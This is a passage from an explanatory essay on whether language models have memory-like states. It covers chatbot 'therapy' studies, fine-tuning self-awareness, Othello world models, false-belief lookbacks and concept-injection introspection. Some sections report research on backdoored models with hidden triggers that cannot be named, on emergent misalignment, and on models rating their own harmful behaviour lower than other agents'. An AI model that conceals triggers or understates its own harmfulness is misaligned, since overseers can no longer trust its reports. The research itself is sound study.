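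Kormilitzin's explanation deals well with the first two reasons. In a continuous conversation, the earlier answers stay in the context window, so a model can return to the same events just to keep its story coherent. A chatbot playing an anxious client will also fill in an anxiety questionnaire as that client would, so the agreement between story and scores may come from the role. The differences between chatbots are harder to attribute to therapy transcripts, since the companies presumably train on many of the same ones. But the companies also give their chatbots different styles and policies, which could lead them to produce different versions of the same script.

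### Resets, contradiction and banned words

For the revision, Khadangi and colleagues ran 525 sessions with five versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, with the products' memory features switched off. The researchers checked each answer for eleven themes, including shame, fear of replacement, training and limits, and whoever coded the answers did not know which condition each came from. Dolan (2026) covered the experiments in September in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, as did Inc. Russia, which notes that the work has not yet been peer reviewed.

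In the first experiment, half the sessions were continuous conversations and the other half used a new chat for every question. The new chats produced 96.4% as many themes as the continuous conversations, so the stories don't depend on a build-up of earlier answers. Conversation history did have some effect, since themes became more frequent as a continuous conversation went on but slightly less frequent over the same sequence of questions in new chats.

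Recurrence after a reset shows that the models have a stable disposition to tell such stories. But every new chat repeated the role instructions and ran on the same weights, so the story would recur whether the weights held a record of a painful training or only a habit of answering therapists' questions in this way. GPT-OSS 120B's tendency to choose "planet" as a Hangman word also survives a reset, and that is not evidence that it remembers an earlier game.

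Khadangi and colleagues also point out that the first answers contained the same number of themes in both conditions. This comparison can't show whether conversational history matters, because neither condition had any at the first question.

In another experiment, the therapist interrupted after five questions with a summary that the model was to treat as authoritative. According to the summary, the client saw its history in technical terms, without shame, and did not regard evaluation as punishment. The themes didn't detectably decline. However, the summary mentioned shame, punishment and replacement, and the researchers acknowledge that these words may have prompted the model to return to those themes.

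A third experiment banned words such as "training", "developers" and "safety filters". Explicit mentions of training fell from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers, while shame changed little, from 42.3% to 44.0%. Paraphrased accounts of training rose from 22.3% to 29.1%, but this difference could be chance. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the underlying content remained available without its usual vocabulary. However, models that paraphrased were following their instructions, which told them to translate the banned ideas into everyday language.

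The theme count also includes statements that are true of chatbots. When the researchers asked for unemotional answers in the third person, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but 60% still mentioned training, 99% mentioned limits, and the total count barely changed. A paragraph from a technical manual would score on several of these themes, so a stable total doesn't mean that the answers still told the story of a painful childhood.

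The interviewer's manner had the largest effect. The average GAD-7 score was 13.1 with a warm therapist, 14.0 with a cognitive therapist who asked for each answer to be restated more positively, and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. It was exactly 0 when the instructions invited the models to say that talk of feelings would be misleading (excluding one session in which the model declined to answer). The models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the difference.

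Another reason to doubt the high scores is that the questions in these sessions were about how often each problem had occurred "over the last 2 weeks". A chatbot in a new conversation with its memory features off has no record of the previous two weeks, so it can't be reporting on them when it answers "nearly every day". The same applies to the scores of zero, which probably reflect the interviewer's instructions as much as the high scores do.

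Khadangi and colleagues compare ten results with three explanations and judge that a stable schema fits nine of the results. They find role-play consistent with three results and the other seven inconclusive, so none counts against it. They now define the schema as a reproducible pattern in the output, and make no claim about an internal representation or suffering. With this definition, their conclusion is compatible with Kormilitzin's, since a model could have learned the pattern from its training text.

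### Models whose training researchers controlled

Nobody outside the companies can compare Gemini's story with a full record of its training, but researchers can make that kind of comparison if they do some of the training themselves. In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. One set contained economic decisions in which the risky option was always chosen, and another contained computer code with security flaws. Afterwards, with no examples in the context window, the models could describe themselves as taking risks or as writing insecure code.

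This ability, called behavioural self-awareness, is much better evidence than a therapy transcript, because the researchers knew what they had changed and the models could not have copied their descriptions from the new training examples. The ability was more limited in models that had learned to behave differently when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes detect that they had a trigger, but by default they could not name it.

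Later studies support the basic result. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on a narrow set of bad answers, which made them harmful more generally, and then reversed the effect with further training. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions rated themselves.

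*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small addition to a model's weights can produce this kind of self-awareness, and that adding one fixed direction to the activations reproduces most of the effect. The ability was specific to each behaviour, so a model that can describe its attitude to risk may be unable to describe its other behaviours.

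*Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict properties of their own particular replies were better at it than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

The evidence that chatbots can describe themselves accurately is weaker for tendencies that nobody deliberately trained in. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine evaluations of behaviour. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. The researchers then asked the model to predict these rates and compared its predictions with the actual rates.

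Models' predictions from a description of the situation barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04 on average). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when they averaged the other models' predictions about themselves. A model's answers matched its own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.25). The one clear effect of asking in the second person was that models estimated their own harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

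These results don't contradict the fine-tuning studies. Betley and colleagues gave a model a strong, uniform tendency and asked whether it had one. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a model's ordinary behaviour varied between situations, which is a much harder question. The therapists' questions are closer to the second kind, because nobody gave Gemini distinctive training to test whether it would detect it. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that self-descriptions come largely from a shared picture of AI assistants in the training text.

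The therapy data fit that suspicion fairly well. The three chatbot families came from companies with separate training programmes, yet they gave much the same life story. When Khadangi and colleagues compared how often each theme appeared in each family, the similarity was between 0.947 and 0.971, where 1 would mean identical proportions. These figures are less striking than they look, because lists of positive numbers tend to score high on this measure.

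### Memory of training or knowledge of a disposition?

A woman who flinches whenever a dog comes near can truthfully say that dogs frighten her. A dog may have bitten her when she was two, and the bite may have caused both the fear and the statement, but she can make the statement without remembering the bite. A model that describes itself as risk-seeking is in much the same position. Its training left a lasting state in the weights that helps produce an accurate answer. But the answer describes what the model is like now, and it could be accurate without preserving anything else about the training.

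The trigger result supports the same conclusion, because the models could detect an odd feature of their behaviour but could not report what the examples contained. The fixed-direction result supports it too. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model describe itself as risk-seeking, the model can give that description without having had the training.

Vaugrante and colleagues' repaired models offer a way to separate the two possibilities, since they had been through harmful training that the original model had not. Their self-ratings followed their current behaviour, but they could still have retained some trace of the harmful stage, because they were asked only how harmful they were at the time. To test for such a trace, the researchers would have to ask the repaired models whether they had ever been trained on harmful answers, and put the same question to models that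 behave equally well but never had that training.

A model can also describe its past accurately because somebody has told it about that past. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before. The models had retained information about their past, but it came from a written record.

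### The therapy stories and the four lines of evidence

Of the four lines of evidence, the therapy studies come closest to providing held-out consistency. The same themes appeared in the new chats, where no answer could influence another. But agreement on themes is a loose standard. A stricter test would be to ask the model for the same detail in several new chats, such as which failure came first or what the testers said, and compare the answers with one another and with the company's records. Agreement alone could reflect a default answer, as with Hangman words.

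To show a behavioural dissociation, the experimenter needs to change the training and keep the prompt the same. The therapy experiments changed the prompt and kept the training the same. Khadangi and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. If a copy saved before any red-teaming also described red-teaming as a betrayal, the story could not have come from the red-teaming itself. They also suggest assigning the models other identities. Every set of instructions named the product, so Gemini might produce Grok's story if the therapist addressed it as Grok.

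Probes and ablations would require an open model or a company's help. A probe that detected shame while the model was writing about shame would only be detecting the surface text. To provide evidence of memory, the probe would have to distinguish copies of a model with different training histories while they processed identical text. An ablation should then make the model's account of its training less accurate without harming its general knowledge of how companies train chatbots. If both got worse, the account probably drew on that general knowledge.

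### A blind-matching test

Much of this uncertainty exists because the general outline of chatbot training is public. A more decisive test would be whether an outsider can match each of several unpublished training histories to the right model's account.

An experimenter could start with 20 pairs of identical copies of an open model. In one pair, she might train the first copy on chess commentary and then on recipes, and the second on the same material in the opposite order. In other pairs, the two copies' training would differ in other ways. She would then ask each copy what it had been trained on and in what order. A judge who didn't know which account came from which copy would match the two accounts from each pair to the two training histories.

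A judge who guesses has a one in two chance of getting each pair right. Of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers over 20 pairs, 21,700 contain at least 15 right answers, so the chance of guessing 15 or more correctly is about 2%. The chance for 14 or more is nearly 6%, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark if the experimenter fixes it in advance.

The calculation treats the pairs as independent, so they need different histories. If every pair used the chess and recipe orders, and finishing with recipes happened to make a model's prose warmer, a judge who associated warm prose with recipes might get all 20 right by one lucky guess. Twenty accounts from one pair of models would have a similar flaw.

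Even with varied histories, a judge might do well because the copies now behave differently. For example, a model just trained on chess commentary may fill its account with chess metaphors. Having the models answer in a fixed form, such as a choice between two possible histories, avoids part of this problem. The experimenter should also borrow a control from Blandfort and Pawar and have another model write an account of each copy's training after reading samples of its behaviour. If the judge matches those accounts equally well, the copies have shown no knowledge of their training beyond what an observer could infer.

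To distinguish memory from knowledge of a disposition, the experimenter could run the test on two sets of 20 pairs. In the first set, the copies in each pair would differ in both history and current behaviour. In the second, their histories would differ, but further training would have made their behaviour as similar as possible, as with a repaired model and one that was never harmful. If the models succeeded only on the first set, that would suggest that they describe what they are like now. If they also succeeded on the second, some information about the earlier training would have survived apart from the behaviour and would be helping to produce their answers.

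A failure would be less conclusive than a success. A judge who could use a model's account to match 90% of pairs in the long run would get at least 15 out of 20 right about 99% of the time. At a long-run rate of 75%, that falls to about 62%, so the experimenter would need more pairs to detect a weak memory. A model might also retain something about its training that it can't put into words.

Companies could run the same test on their own chatbots. Companies routinely train several versions of a model differently, and an outside judge, under a confidentiality agreement, could try to match each version's account of its training to its actual training history. To test Gemini, Google would include another of its models that had never been through red-teaming, and the judge would have to tell from the two models' accounts which one had.

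## The same tests applied to world models and theory of mind

A program might predict legal moves in a board game without keeping track of the board, just as Gemini can write about its training without a record of it. Researchers have studied cases like this since 2022, using much the same methods as for memory. They have an advantage with board games because they can work out exactly what is on the board after every move.

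A world model is an internal state that tracks a situation and guides a system's output. In a board game, the situation is which piece, if any, is on each square. The rival explanation is that the program has learned which moves tend to follow which, and that nothing inside it corresponds to the board. A world model need not be a state that an earlier event left behind, because a program could work out the situation again from the text each time. In that respect, saying that a program has a world model is a weaker claim than saying it has memory-like organisation.

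### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the position.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was a single token, and the network was given no information about the rules or the shape of the board. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller set of championship games. In new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version, 5.17% for the championship version and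 93.29% for an untrained network.

Othello-GPT had not simply memorised games. Othello has four possible first moves, and the researchers trained another version of the model without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes always got at least 20% of the squares wrong, but a more complex, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network, so it couldn't compute the board from just any activations. The caution is still reasonable, since training might make the list of moves easier to read without producing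 a board.

Editing the board gave better evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour there, and let the network finish its prediction. They compared its top moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted each missing or wrongly included move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. When they edited boards into positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment. The network could not have copied those answers from games in its training data.

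### A simpler code for the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The probes had been trained to identify discs as black or white, but Othello-GPT represents them as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't reverse its reading according to whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white.

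A linear probe can do little computing of its own, so this result largely removes the doubt about the nonlinear probe. It also made the edits simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed direction to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

They also found that from about the thirtieth move on, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The order should be the reverse if the network used the board to work out the legal moves. Simple shortcuts may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in late positions (0.112 errors), so the network seems to use the board alongside any shortcuts.

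In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves and repeated the test on them. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board.

The Othello studies supplied probes, interventions and accurate predictions on held-out games. They did not include a double dissociation or a direct check that the network treats two routes to the same position alike. They also do not show that the network carries the board state forward from one move to the next. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. The network apparently works out the position from the whole list of moves each time, so it mainly retains that list from earlier in the game.

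### Directions for a city that doesn't fit together

Predicting legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

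Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained transformers on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, east, east". Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. The models gave good directions, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

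The researchers then tested whether each model's directions fitted a single map. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. The same turns are then possible for both, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. Vafa and colleagues call this sequence compression. They also measured distinction, which is whether a model identifies continuations that are possible from one place but not from another. Compression tests held-out consistency, since the model completes each route without seeing the other.

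The table also includes their results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. All scores run from 0 to 1. The legal-move and probe figures for Othello come from Li and colleagues, whose nonlinear probe predicted one square at a time.

| Training data | Legal next step | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
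| Taxi, random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the random-game version of Othello-GPT passes. Nanda and colleagues studied this version, so the best-known evidence for a world model comes from a network that also passes the best-known test used to argue against one. The championship version fails the compression test completely, although a probe can recover most of the board from its activations. Training on random moves shows a network many routes to each position, which may be why it gave better results in both domains.

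Compression is a strict test. The researchers sampled up to 30 continuations after one route. The model failed the comparison if, after the other route, it gave any turn in any of those continuations a probability below 1%. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, the model would pass only about half the comparisons (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The random-walk model's score of 0.50 could therefore come from rare failures on individual continuations.

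Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. The map had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A second map, which they drew from correct directions corrupted at the model's own error rate, was much closer to the real Manhattan. Scattered errors therefore don't explain the model's map very well.

An incoherent map also made the models fragile. When the experimenters forced the taxi models to take detours, the models often failed to find a valid route to the destination. The Othello networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced 10% of the championship version's chosen moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game version.

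The researchers also gave language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged a further statement differently depending on which set it had been given, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. The result still shows that a model can solve a puzzle correctly while making conflicting judgements about the intermediate steps.

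### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could use what it had learned for a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

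Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape, but Newton explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them. To see which approach the network resembled, the researchers trained it further on a limited number of examples of the force on a planet, then looked for the formula that best fit its predictions in other cases. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the researchers instead gave a simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

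But predicting an orbit doesn't require Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a simpler version of the problem and varied how many past positions each was given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse (*R*² about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the dimensions. The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

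So a network that fails a test for Newton's law may have a different internal state that works well for its task. Liu and colleagues have not shown that this was true of the network in the 2025 study. They found that its internal map of positions was rather coarse, and their own networks represented positions differently. They also used probes but did not edit the activations, so it is unclear whether the networks used the ellipses or forces that the probes could read.

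In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences leading to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves scored 0.703, while one without that earlier training scored 0.708. The earlier training made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 compared with 0.843), apparently because it tended to group boards that allow the same next moves.

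But that training did teach the transformer something useful about the board, even if the transformer did not rely on the exact position by default when learning a new task. After further training to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch.

### How a probe can succeed while consistency fails

A linear probe can identify a taxi's current corner with 100% accuracy even when the model's compression score is zero. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one giving the corner and the other depending on the route the taxi took to get there. The probe can put all its weight on the first number, but if the model uses both to choose the next turn, it may give different directions to two taxis at the same corner.

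The model might also not use the number that the probe reads. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared the changes to an activation that would most affect a board-state probe with those that would most affect the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles, so a small change that strongly altered the probe's reading had very little effect on the move. The paper infers that the causal link between the board state read by the probe and the predicted move is weak.

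That finding concerns different networks, and it doesn't undo the edits to Othello-GPT, where changing the board did change the moves.

People who see a world model in Othello-GPT infer that a network trained only on moves can build and use an internal board. Vafa and colleagues infer that accurate predictions and readable internal states don't guarantee a coherent model of the whole domain. These conclusions are compatible. The championship network probably tracks many squares, but someone who needs it to complete an unusual game still can't rely on it.

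### False beliefs and altered stories

Theory of mind is the ability to track other people's mental states, such as beliefs and intentions. It helps predict what people will do, which often depends more on what they believe than on what is true. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move will say that Sally will look in the basket. Children develop this ability between the ages of about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

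In early 2023, Michal Kosinski gave language models variations on false-belief tasks and concluded that they could match nine-year-old children. In a version published in 2024, he used 40 newly written tasks and found that GPT-4 performed about as well as six-year-olds.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded by changing details of Kosinski's stories. In one type of story, someone finds a closed bag that contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but the model still answered as if she relied on the label. A model that had learned the usual ending of such stories would make this mistake.

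The mistake has another possible explanation. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the stories one step at a time to find out where the models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could make that error and still track beliefs correctly once the story states what each person knows. Ullman's results were good evidence against a robust theory of mind in the models of the time, but they didn't show which part of it was missing.

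Those results are too old to describe current models. Newer studies go beyond a handful of classic stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 open models, and *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a behavioural test and reports deficits in how models represent their own mental states. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) treats beliefs that change over time as a memory problem. For example, if Sally returns and opens the box, a model must update the belief it attributes to her but keep the old one to answer a question about what she thought before.

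### How a model looks up a belief

Behavioural tests can't show how a model reaches a correct answer about a belief. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama-3-70B and two other open models reach such answers. All three did well on simple stories about beliefs. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

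The researchers propose that the model answers in four steps:

1. As it reads the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and the cup together with the marker for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the end of the text. Attention finds the matching markers at "coffee" and brings back the drink's marker, "second drink".
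4. Attention then uses that marker to find the second drink and bring back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. The model puts one copy of a marker beside the information and another where it will need that information, and attention later connects them. An induction head matches the current token itself and doesn't need a second copy.

The best evidence comes from an activation patching experiment. The researchers wrote another story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the last token of this story's prompt into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

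Beer is the wrong answer in both stories and doesn't appear in the second, but it is the first drink in the original. The copied activation must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original text. The proposed mechanism predicts this error, which a fluent guess would be unlikely to produce.

Other patches tested the earlier steps. Swapping the activations at the two drinks, between layers 33 and 38, made the model name the wrong drink. Changing the markers at the characters and containers had the same effect between layers 20 and 34, but only if the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of each marker changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same.

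Some stories also said whether one character could see the other. If Bob can see Carla, he should know what is in her cup, so the model has to connect the sentence about what he can see with the later question. Prakash and colleagues changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink by patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23, or the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, patching either place alone failed, but patching both worked. They take this as evidence of a third lookback, which needs matching markers in both places. They are less sure what information it brings back.

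These experiments used 80 stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly, so they help explain its successes but not its failures. The stories also stated who could see whom, so the model didn't have to work this out, a step that Pi and colleagues found models often miss. In the story about Bob and Carla, each character is either right about a drink or doesn't know what it is. A model could use the same lookup to answer a question about which drink is in which cup, which involves no beliefs. The study is therefore better evidence that the model tracks who did what than that it has a general understanding of minds.

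This is strong evidence of memory-like organisation within a conversation. A sentence about Carla leaves a state at the word "coffee". That state persists in the context, stays separate from the one for Bob, and helps produce the answer. The names of a character and a container are a sufficient cue to retrieve the drink.

### What memory research can take from the two debates

The evidence came in a different order in each debate. In the Othello case, Li and colleagues published the probes and the edits together, and tests of coherence and transfer came two or three years later. The debate over theory of mind began with models' scores on stories written for people. Results on altered stories undermined those scores almost immediately, and detailed evidence about the mechanism came later.

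The two debates also differed in which result persuaded people. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work in 2023 when he concluded that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits support this conclusion for the board, but denies that the term "world model" justifies broader claims about what a model can do. In the theory-of-mind debate, the altered stories seem to have had the most influence, because anyone could read one and see the model's mistake.

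Claims about chatbots' memory have mostly followed the second pattern, in which impressive answers came first and controls came later. A tester can use Ullman's method of changing a detail so that the correct answer reverses but the story stays familiar. For example, if a user who has often mentioned living in Leeds says she has moved to York, a chatbot that relies on the most frequently mentioned city may still recommend restaurants in Leeds. Pi and colleagues' method would then help the tester find out whether the chatbot lost the message about York or failed to infer that she would want to eat near home.

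Sequence compression needs more care in a test of episodic memory, because a model that compressed perfectly would fail. Suppose a second user has always lived in York. A chatbot should now treat the two users alike when they ask for a nearby restaurant, just as Othello-GPT should treat two routes to the same board alike. But if they ask where they used to live, the answers should differ. An Othello player can forget how the discs got where they are, whereas a record of particular events has to keep the history.

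The lookback experiment suggests a more precise version of the Hangman test. Suppose the private note in one game lists "plant" and "chess", with the second word as the secret, and the note in another game lists "tiger" and "melon", with the first word as the secret. The researcher copies the activation from just before the reveal in the second game into the first game. If the activation contains the word itself, the model should reveal "tiger". If it contains only a reference to the first word on the list, the model should reveal "plant", which is the secret in neither game.

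## The same tests applied to introspection and a global workspace

The lookback experiments changed a model's internal state to see how its answers about a story changed. Researchers have done the same with a model's answers about itself. A model introspects if its report on one of its internal states depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

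A model can also describe itself correctly without introspecting. It may have learned in training that it is a transformer, or it may infer its state from text that anyone could read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which models judged their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A different model, given only the same prompt and text, judged the temperature just as well.

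Philosophers call a person's special way of knowing their own mental states privileged access. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face or what you say. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes privileged access in its definition of introspection. Under this definition, a model introspects only if its method of learning about its own states is more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge.

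### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection by planting a known concept in a model's activations. Anthropic, Lindsey's employer, first announced the study in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about [word]" for 50 words, such as "dust" and "bread". He subtracted the average for 100 other words from each recording to get a list of numbers for each concept. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about, and added one of the lists to its activations while it processed the question.

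He counted a trial as a success only if the model wrote coherently, named the right concept, and reported a thought before or while naming it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. When nothing was planted, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have only about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a false alarm, so the true rate is probably below 3%.

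The 20% comes from the best of many combinations of layer and strength, so it somewhat overstates the model's ability. But a model that never raises false alarms and has to name the right word can't reach 20% by luck. In the other trials, the model usually detected nothing. When "ocean" was injected, one reply denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

To test whether planting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey planted the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought just so it could mention the planted word, so Lindsey let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

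Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other Claude models, the more capable ones were not consistently better. Base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, raised many false alarms and did no better overall than if they had detected nothing. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left out that explanation and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept itself.

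### Noticing something without knowing what

Naming the planted word is less impressive than noticing that something was planted, because the planted activation stays in place while the model writes and would push almost any reply towards that word. When Lindsey planted random directions instead of concepts, he had to make them much stronger, but Opus 4.1 still claimed to detect something in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, which included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

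Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to make up common, concrete ones. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. They attribute the ability largely to training after pretraining, which is consistent with the base models' poor results. Lindsey co-wrote the second paper, so Lederman and Mahowald's replication is the more independent of the two.

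If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the models have something like a smoke alarm, which goes off for any fire. That would be a real internal signal, but memory-like organisation requires keeping items apart, and this signal wouldn't do that.

### The disowned word

In the experiment closest to memory, the experimenter asks a model about something it has apparently just done. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply before it can answer. This is called prefilling. The experimenter then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically say, correctly, that it was an accident.

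Lindsey then ran the same conversation again, but added the concept of bread to the activations over the user's sentence, before the word appeared in the reply. Opus 4.1 was then less likely to answer that the word was unintended, and in the examples he prints, it answered that it had meant to say "bread".

A model could judge whether it meant the word by rereading the sentence and working out whether "bread" was a likely response. Or it could consult the activations from before the reply, which include its prediction of what it was about to say. The visible text was the same in both versions of the conversation, so a judgement based on the text alone would have been the same in both, and the altered activations must have changed the judgement.

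Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

- He planted a different, random concept over the sentence, in case any disturbance would do. When he compared models, he counted only the effect beyond this control or beyond planting nothing, whichever led the model to disown the word less often.
- He planted the matching concept over the later question instead. This did not have a similar effect, so having bread in the activations when the user asks the question is not enough.
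- He asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the planted concept had not simply overwritten it.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 again showed the largest effect, though many of the other models showed it to some degree.

The Hangman experiments needed this comparison, in which the visible text is the same but the hidden state differs. Lindsey could create that difference only by altering the activations directly.

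The experiment meets most of the conditions for memory-like organisation. Planting the concept is the earlier event. The resulting state lasts until the next turn, its effect depends on which concept it contains, and the model uses it in its answer. But the experiment doesn't test whether a partial cue can bring the state back. The word is already in the conversation when the user asks about it, so the experiment tests what psychologists call recognition rather than recall.

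It is also unclear what kind of state the model drew on. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between the raw sentence and a finished "intention" to say a particular word. The planted concept may have left the model with a record that it was about to say "bread". Or it may have led the model to associate the sentence with bread, so that the word seemed a natural response when the model processed the sentence again. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule out the second possibility, since a person can repeat a sentence word for word and still associate it with bread.

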